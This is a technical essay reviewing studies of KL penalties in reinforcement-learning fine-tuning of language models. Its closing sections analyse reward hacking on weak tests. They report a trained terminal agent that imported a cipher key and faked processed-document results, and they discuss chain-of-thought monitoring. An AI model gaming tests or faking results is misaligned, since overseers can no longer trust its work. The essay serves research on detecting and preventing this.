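Fine-tuning does not always lower pass@k. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed well ahead of their starting models for every k up to 16. For a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lead narrowed as k grew. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a loss that appears at 128 or 256. But when k is large, guessing can also produce a high score. Random answers to a question with four options achieve a pass@16 of 99%.

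### Rehearsing the starting model's answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that both the usual penalty and its absence let variety shrink. (This is a different group from the one that designed the dialogue reward.) They propose divergences that take samples from the starting model. The simplest is the reversed one, which splits into

KL(π_ref‖π) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ log π_ref(y) ] − E_{y∼π_ref}[ log π(y) ].

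The first part of the divergence doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the divergence amounts to maximum-likelihood training on the starting model's own answers. Developers can generate these answers once and save them, so no reference model has to run during training.

Before training, Li and colleagues sample eight answers to each question. For Llama, they count a question as mastered if at least six answers are correct. They train the policy on the remaining questions with reward alone. On the mastered questions, they use no reward, only a divergence term that keeps the policy close to saved correct answers. A second version replaces the reversed KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

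They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the BIRD dataset to write database queries, then tested it on BIRD, on another query dataset, Spider, and on six sets of math problems not used in training. For the single-answer columns, the model chose the most probable token at each step. The math column averages pass@k, with k between 8 and 64.

| | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 | Math, pass@k |
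|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Usual penalty, β = 0.01 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Saved answers, reversed KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Saved answers, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Every method improved single-answer results on BIRD but lowered pass@16 on both query datasets, BIRD and Spider. Using saved answers largely prevented the drop in math and reduced it on Spider. On BIRD, it worked about as well as the usual penalty.

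The results only partly support the claim that the usual penalty speeds up the loss of variety. DAPO is the fairest comparison because the penalised run differed from it only in the penalty. The penalty raised pass@16 on both query datasets and lowered it only in math. Not every model loses variety. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, average pass@k rose from 65.4 to about 68 with or without the usual penalty, and to 70.4 and 70.7 with the two versions that used saved answers.

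The direction of the divergence also probably doesn't explain the gains. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded too, and dropping one of two equally likely types raises it by only 0.22 nats, less than it raises the usual penalty. However, the Jensen–Shannon term had a weight of 0.2 in these runs, 20 times that of the KL terms. The comparison run with the usual penalty followed standard GRPO practice, which normally puts k3 in the loss. If that run did the same, the average gradient of its penalty at each token was already that of the reversed divergence.

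A more plausible explanation is that the saved answers keep exposing the policy to outputs it has stopped producing. A penalty computed on the policy's own samples can't bring back an answer that never appears in those samples. The method also stops rewarding the policy on questions it has mastered, which might preserve variety by itself.

Li and colleagues also varied how many questions had saved answers. With all 8,958 training questions in both the reward and divergence terms, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on BIRD, above the starting model, and to 90.3% on Spider. But single-answer accuracy on BIRD fell to 57.4%, below GRPO without a penalty. With saved answers only for the 692 questions that the starting model got right in all eight attempts, single-answer accuracy was 61.4% and pass@16 was 73.5%. They recommend this stricter threshold.

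A separate test began with a model that wrote queries in five distinct styles. After training with the usual penalty, most outputs had a single style, while the reversed divergence preserved several. If the five styles were equally common at first, keeping only one would add ln 5, or 1.61 nats, to the usual divergence. At β = 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.016 points of reward.

More variety is not always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual order worked better than the reversed one on math problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The paper suggests that the reversed order kept entropy higher than the task required.

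### Forgetting other tasks

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the likelihood loss on a fixed set of good answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used a pass/fail reward and no divergence penalty.

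Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. With reinforcement learning, the language models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as they improved at their new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lowered the benchmark scores much more, especially after training on math.

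To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller problem. A network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing. The researchers fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

Forgetting closely followed the divergence from the starting model, measured on the digit task. A quadratic curve in KL(reference‖policy) explained 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96), and runs with both kinds of training fell on the same curve. The usual order, KL(policy‖reference), explained 93%, so this result gives little reason to prefer one order. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

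An intervention by Shenfeld and colleagues provides stronger evidence than these correlations. They calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier ones. The training algorithm therefore seems to affect forgetting mainly through the policy it produces.

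Reinforcement learning stays close to the reference even without a divergence penalty, possibly because the policy learns from its own outputs or because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate these explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own outputs | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
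| A fixed set of outputs | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

Both methods in the first row stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less because they trained on the policy's own outputs. Training on a fixed dataset can pull the policy towards answers it would almost never give.

Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old skills, or whether the relation holds for the largest models. They also did not test methods that generate text during training but learn from outdated samples. Their proof that training reaches the nearest successful policy relies on an assumption about the class of policies that neural networks generally do not satisfy.

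### A direct test of the penalty

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between the two kinds of training and also tested training without the penalty. Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters were trained to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve number puzzles. The supervised models learned from answers written by a larger Llama model, and GRPO used β = 0.05. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

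| | Instructions: gain / drop | Knowledge: gain / drop | Puzzles: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Setting the penalty weight β to zero left the trade-off between gains and drops about the same, except for the Llama models trained on instructions, so the penalty was mostly unnecessary for preserving earlier skills in these experiments. Chen and colleagues, like Shenfeld and colleagues, attribute this preservation to training on the policy's own outputs.

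Those outputs have to be fairly recent. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. The forgetting is surprising because correct answers from the starting model are samples from the filtered model, the closest policy that always succeeds. The network probably never reached that target, because it had at most five answers per question and could overfit them. In the instruction-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama, the measured divergence was 52.4 nats, compared with 2.6 for GRPO.

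Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. A straight line would therefore explain only about 27% of the variation. One Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 nats and lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model trained by GRPO on number puzzles had a divergence of 70.6 nats and lost nothing. Divergence may predict forgetting well within one task, but the same divergence may go with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks.

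### Where the accounts agree and clash

Chen and colleagues credit "reverse KL" with preserving skills, while Li and colleagues blame it for losing variety. Li and colleagues measure the divergence from the reference model, whereas Chen and colleagues measure it from the best policy, which for penalised reinforcement learning is the tilted distribution. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(best policy‖policy), and reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy‖best policy). Lambert explains that the key difference is whether the samples come from the target or from the policy being trained.

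A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows why learning from the policy's own samples can preserve old skills. The target has two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A policy with a single curve has to move or stretch to cover the new one. By the time it has learned the new task, it has lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve under reinforcement learning's order of the divergence and 0.64 under the supervised order. A policy that starts with two curves can move one and leave the other almost untouched under reinforcement learning's order, while under the supervised order it loses 0.12 of the overlap. A language model presumably resembles the second case more than the first. But when Chen and colleagues moved the new target further away, the policy began to forget under reinforcement learning too.

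The findings on unpenalised training are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues report that training on database queries without the penalty damaged math skills, while the other two groups found almost no damage to unrelated skills. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues counted success over many attempts, while the others mostly measured ordinary accuracy. A policy can keep its usual solution to a math problem and lose the rarer ones. Measuring both on the same trained models would test this explanation.

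### Heuristic rewards and nearby exploits

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both used rewards that measured task success fairly directly. Of the policies that earn such a reward, the one closest to the starting model mostly gives correct answers that the starting model could already produce. With a heuristic reward, the closest high-scoring policy may do little of what the designers want.

Suppose 1% of the reference model's outputs pass a rule as intended and 4% pass by exploiting a flaw in it. The policy closest to the reference that always passes keeps these proportions, so 80% of its outputs are exploits. Its divergence from the reference is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. The closest policy that always passes as intended is further away, at ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. A preference for solutions near the reference therefore favours the exploit here, whether that preference comes from a vanishing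 penalty or from learning on the policy's own outputs.

Learning from the policy's own outputs does not guarantee a solution close to the reference model. In the sulphur experiment by Olivecrona and colleagues, the policy that produced carbon chains was far from the reference, although much closer policies could have earned the full reward. If the reward is graded instead of pass/fail, a single rare exploit may earn the highest score. The policy may take a while to sample that exploit, but training will reinforce it once it appears.

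Methods that protect variety can make this worse. In the earlier example with four outputs, the exploit was far more common under the reversed penalty than under the usual one at the same β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads the policy to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. Without a further penalty, the exploit in the example would then make up 62.5% of the output, however rare it was in the reference model. Rehearsing saved answers has a similar weakness, because a flawed rule would also select the starting model's exploits.

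## Training on checkable rewards without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models returned to reward-only training in 2025 and 2026 because their rewards test answers directly, the penalty becomes large over very long outputs, and the reference model, a second copy of a big model, takes up memory. They limit how far the policy can move from the recent version that produced the training samples, rather than from the reference model. This restricts how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves in total, so an incomplete test can still lead it far from what its designers want.

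### Why developers dropped the penalty

There is reason to keep a policy trained against a reward model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. But a program that compares a final number with the known answer works equally well however unusual the preceding reasoning is. Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and gives this as a reason the penalty now plays a smaller role.

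Long outputs also make the penalty large. A policy that diverges by 0.01 nats per token and writes 50,000 tokens on a programming task has a total divergence of 500 nats. Even at β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for passing a test worth one point.

In theory, a policy can reliably solve problems that the reference model sometimes solves while diverging from it by only a few nats. But training also changes wording that doesn't affect the answer, and the divergence from these changes adds up over thousands of tokens. A penalty discourages these changes and useful changes of the same size equally.

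Memory matters more as models grow. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so a frozen copy at two bytes per parameter would take about 2.1 terabytes, filling the memory of 26 processors that hold 80 GB each.

### Which recipes dropped it

The move away from the penalty was gradual, and some developers kept it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites large training recipes with and without the penalty, and Lambert describes several later ones. The table combines both accounts and adds DAPO.

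| Recipe | Year | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi k1.5 | 2025 | Yes |
| DAPO | 2025 | No |
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | No |
| Magistral | 2025 | No |
| Composer 2, Cursor's coding model | 2026 | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | No |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | 2025–2026 | No |

DeepSeek-R1, which made training on checkable rewards famous, used the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Faster improvement doesn't show which method produces the better final model. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments on images, training with the penalty took longer but reached the same reward with better image quality.

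Lambert states that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, while Mittal and colleagues count the earlier Kimi k1.5 among the penalised recipes. The developers may have dropped the penalty between versions, or the two accounts may use the term differently. A penalty on the distance from the latest version of the policy is a KL penalty, but it needs no fixed reference model and doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

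### A test with terminal agents

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. The model types commands and reads the results for up to 64 rounds, after which tests check its work. A small divergence penalty made training collapse less severe but also lowered reward. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.

A penalty usually lowers the reward, because the policy no longer maximises reward alone. This is a loss only to the extent that the tests measure what the designers want. A higher reward without the penalty therefore supports dropping it if the tests are good, but is harder to interpret otherwise.

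The team found other ways to prevent the collapse, which had often occurred after about 300 training steps:

- They computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and the added precision reduced the mismatch.
- They sampled 32 attempts per task instead of 8, while keeping the total number of attempts in a batch the same.
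- They made the simulated computers more reliable. This alone could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training up to 1,000.

None of these changes keeps the policy near the reference model. If numerical errors and noisy rewards mainly caused the collapse, the penalty would have treated only a symptom. That would fit the finding that the penalty made the collapse milder but did not prevent it. Lambert, also an author of *TMAX*, adds that instability increased when the model took more than 10 turns and did not occur when it took fewer than 5.

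Without a penalty, the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 improved on the tasks it trained for and on others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Lite | 49.4% | 65.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 46.2% | 55.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics, with a terminal) | 72.2% | 93.3% |

The last two rows show no sign that reward-only training damaged these skills, but both tests gave the model a terminal, which favoured what it had practised. For example, the model had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems.

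Ivison and colleagues also evaluated the model every 100 steps and reported the version with the highest score on Terminal-Bench Lite. Choosing a version this way is a form of early stopping, and it does part of what the penalty would do if the score is reliable.

### What the reward adds to the reference model

Mittal and colleagues tested whether training on rewards only makes the reference model more likely to give the answers it already gave most often. If so, there would be little reason to move far from the reference model. They compared training on correct answers with "distribution sharpening", which makes likely outputs more likely without checking whether they are correct.

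One form of sharpening raises every output's probability to a power α above 1 and rescales the results. With α = 2, an output that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. A more extreme form uses the reference model's log-probability as the reward, so the best policy always produces the single most likely output. This objective keeps the likelihood term of the divergence penalty but omits the entropy term and any reward for correct answers.

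Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on competition problems and tested on MATH-500, which contains 500 such problems. In the fixed-length runs, training ignored the end-of-response marker and scored a set number of tokens.

| | Stopped early | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Sharpening, fixed length | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct answers only | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Correct answers only, fixed length | 65.8% | 65.8% |

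Sharpening came within 3.3 percentage points of the reward-trained model if training stopped at the right time, but its accuracy collapsed if training continued. The optimiser was working properly, because the log-probability it was maximising kept rising during the collapse. In effect, the reference model's likelihood served as a proxy reward, and the policy over-optimised it.

The reason is that short responses tend to have higher probabilities. Suppose a model gives each token of a five-token guess a probability of 0.5 and each token of a 200-token solution 0.95. The guess has a probability of about 3% and the solution about 0.0035%, roughly 900 times lower, even though the model was far more confident in each token of the solution. Sharpening increases the guess's advantage. Olivecrona and colleagues had seen a similar effect when a bonus for log-probability led their policy to write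 small molecules.

Training only on rewards for correct answers did even better on harder problems. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and tested it on three recent mathematics competitions. Reward-only training beat every form of sharpening and raised the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts. In some of the earlier experiments, by contrast, the chance of success over many attempts fell.

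They also combined the two, with a penalty for moving away from a sharpened reference model. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^α · exp( r(y)/β ).

Lower values of β gave higher accuracy and more stable training. On the easier problems, the reward alone worked best. On the harder ones, mild sharpening with α = 1.25 sometimes helped a little. Part of this result comes from the sharpened reference, which favours short answers, so the result is weaker evidence against the ordinary penalty, where α = 1.

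The experiments show that a reward for correct answers provides information missing from the reference model's preferences. The experiments covered only mathematics, models of up to four billion parameters and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Mittal and colleagues suggest studying longer responses and a mixture of tasks next.

### Unfamiliar tasks and outdated samples

The best evidence for keeping a penalty with checkable rewards comes from Shah and colleagues, but it doesn't show that a penalty works better than none on unfamiliar tasks. They measured their gain on science questions by comparing two ways of computing the penalty.

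Their experiments with outdated samples do compare training with and without a penalty. Besides the number puzzles, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using samples from a policy up to 10 updates old. Training was again unstable without a penalty and stable with either of the two sound implementations.

The reference model may still not be the best anchor for such runs. Outdated samples cause trouble because the policy has moved away from the version that generated them. A penalty towards the reference model reduces that gap indirectly, by slowing all movement away from the starting point. Developers can also limit the gap directly, and Lambert reports that training recipes for tool-using models now focus on this.

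### Limits relative to the recent policy

Let μ be the version of the policy that produced the samples and π the version being updated. PPO and GRPO compute the ratio π/μ for each sampled token. With a limit of 20%, they stop pushing a token's probability up once it is 20% above its value under μ, and stop pushing it down once it is 20% below.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, replace the ratio with a direct estimate of the divergence between the two versions. Their method is called divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO). An exact calculation would need the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. The simplest version of DPPO considers only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance between the two versions is then just

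| π(token) − μ(token) |.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO discards a token's gradient only if this difference is already over the limit and the update would increase it further, so updates that reduce the difference are kept.

Ivison and colleagues used DPPO with a limit of 0.1. The table compares the ranges the two rules allow before they cut off further movement.

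| Probability under μ | Ratio limit of 20% | Difference limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0 to 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

The ratio rule is much stricter about rare tokens, which may begin a new line of reasoning, than about common ones. It is also sensitive to numerical error. If the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the training software gives it 0.0002, the ratio is 2, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.0001 and the policy hasn't changed. Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trained faster and more stably than GRPO. Lambert describes related rules in GLM-5 and Kimi's recipes that also discard the gradients of tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions.

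All these limits restart with every new batch, because the updated policy produces the next samples and becomes the new μ. Suppose a policy chooses a number from a normal distribution, and each batch moves its mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. The divergence between one version and the next is

0.1² / 2 = 0.005 nats.

After 100 batches in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10 standard deviations, and the divergence from the starting point is

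10² / 2 = 50 nats.

Measured one at a time, the divergences of the 100 steps add up to only 0.5 nats. But n equal steps in one direction produce n² times the divergence of a single step, and Gao and colleagues observed roughly this growth in their unpenalised runs. If the steps went in random directions, the divergence would grow only in proportion to n and would average 0.5 nats after 100 batches. A reward that consistently favours the same behaviour makes steps in one direction more likely.

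The same calculation applies to an exploit. In the earlier example with four outputs, the reference model produces the exploit D once in a thousand tries. If each output is a single token, D can rise above 90% in as few as 38 batches under the ratio rule and 9 under the difference rule. Real training usually moves more slowly than these limits allow, but neither rule prevents D from eventually becoming the dominant output. A KL penalty with β = 1 would hold D at 3.6% however long training lasted, because it keeps pulling the policy back towards the reference model. DPPO's looser limit on rare tokens helps the policy explore, but it would also help the policy adopt a rare exploit.

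Models trained without the penalty don't always keep drifting from the reference model. In one run Lambert shows, a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on about a million attempts with β = 0. Its reward climbed while its divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, which he calls a healthy pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues describe a tendency of reinforcement learning to find nearby solutions, which may help explain this result, but developers can't use that tendency to set a limit on divergence.

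### A test can be a heuristic too

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when passing the test means doing the task. This is nearly true of mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. Programming tasks are harder to check. Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, inspect 14,601 automatically generated tasks from the dataset behind *TMAX*. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to ensure a correct solution, and that another 10.9% exposed the answer or the tests in files the agent could see. It found problems in all but 7.7%.

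GPT 5.6 Sol then repaired most of the faulty tasks, and the team dropped the rest. They trained the same model on the original and the repaired data.

| | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 ± 1.9 | 20.5 ± 1.7 |
| Original tasks | 59.8 ± 1.8 | 27.3 ± 1.4 |
| Repaired tasks | 65.6 ± 2.0 | 29.6 ± 1.8 |

Ivison and colleagues think the repaired tasks worked better because the model could rely less on shortcuts. Their advantage over the original tasks is about two standard errors on Terminal-Bench Lite, but only about one on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training on the original tasks still improved both scores considerably, so the weak tests seem to have wasted part of the training without leaving the model worse than when it started.

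The model trained on the repaired tasks still cheated occasionally. In a light check of its benchmark runs, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases. In one, the model was supposed to work out a cipher's key by analysing the cipher's behaviour, but it imported the key from the program instead. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero on the benchmark's tests. The check doesn't show whether training caused this behaviour or what effect a penalty would have had.

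The formula for the tilted distribution partly answers that question. A pass/fail test gives a genuine solution and an exploit the same reward, so β affects how often the best policy passes but not the ratio of genuine solutions to exploits among those passes. Suppose the reference model uses a certain exploit 0.01% of the time on every task, and genuinely solves an easy task 10% of the time and a hard task 0.001% of the time.

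| | Easy task: passes | Easy task: exploits | Hard task: passes | Hard task: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10.01% | 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.01% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| β = 0.2 | 94% | 0.09% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.10% | 71% | 64% |

At β = 0.2 the penalty works well. The policy solves the easy task almost every time and mostly fails the hard one, which it could pass only with a very unlikely output. At β = 0.1 it passes the hard task most of the time, and about 91% of those passes are exploits. Developers often use far smaller penalty weights for long reasoning. At β = 0.005, the value Shah and colleagues used for number puzzles, the optimal policy would pass both tasks almost every time and so exploit the hard one in 91% of its attempts.

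Removing such a small penalty sacrifices little protection on the hard task. It could matter more on the easy task, where even a tiny β makes the ideal policy exploit the test only once in a thousand attempts. Without the penalty, a policy that always cheats earns the same reward as that one. However, it is doubtful that a tiny β leads to the better policy in practice, given Dymetman's examples of collapse at small weights.

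Training can also reinforce exploits most easily on hard tasks. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails, and Ivison and colleagues found such groups for about 40% of the sampled tasks. On these tasks, the first attempt that passes receives all the positive reinforcement, whether or not it is a genuine solution. Their standard run has 500 steps, each with 8 tasks and 32 attempts per task, or 128,000 attempts in total. An exploit that works on every task and appears once in 10,000 attempts would occur about 13 times even if training never made it more common.

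Repairing the tests removes the reward for an exploit, which no penalty weight can do. Developers can also read the model's reasoning for signs of cheating. In the cipher task, before submitting its solution, the model wrote that the solution was a cheat. A penalty may make this monitoring less reliable. A preliminary June 2026 report by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that a penalty covering reasoning text can make that text a less faithful account of what the model does.
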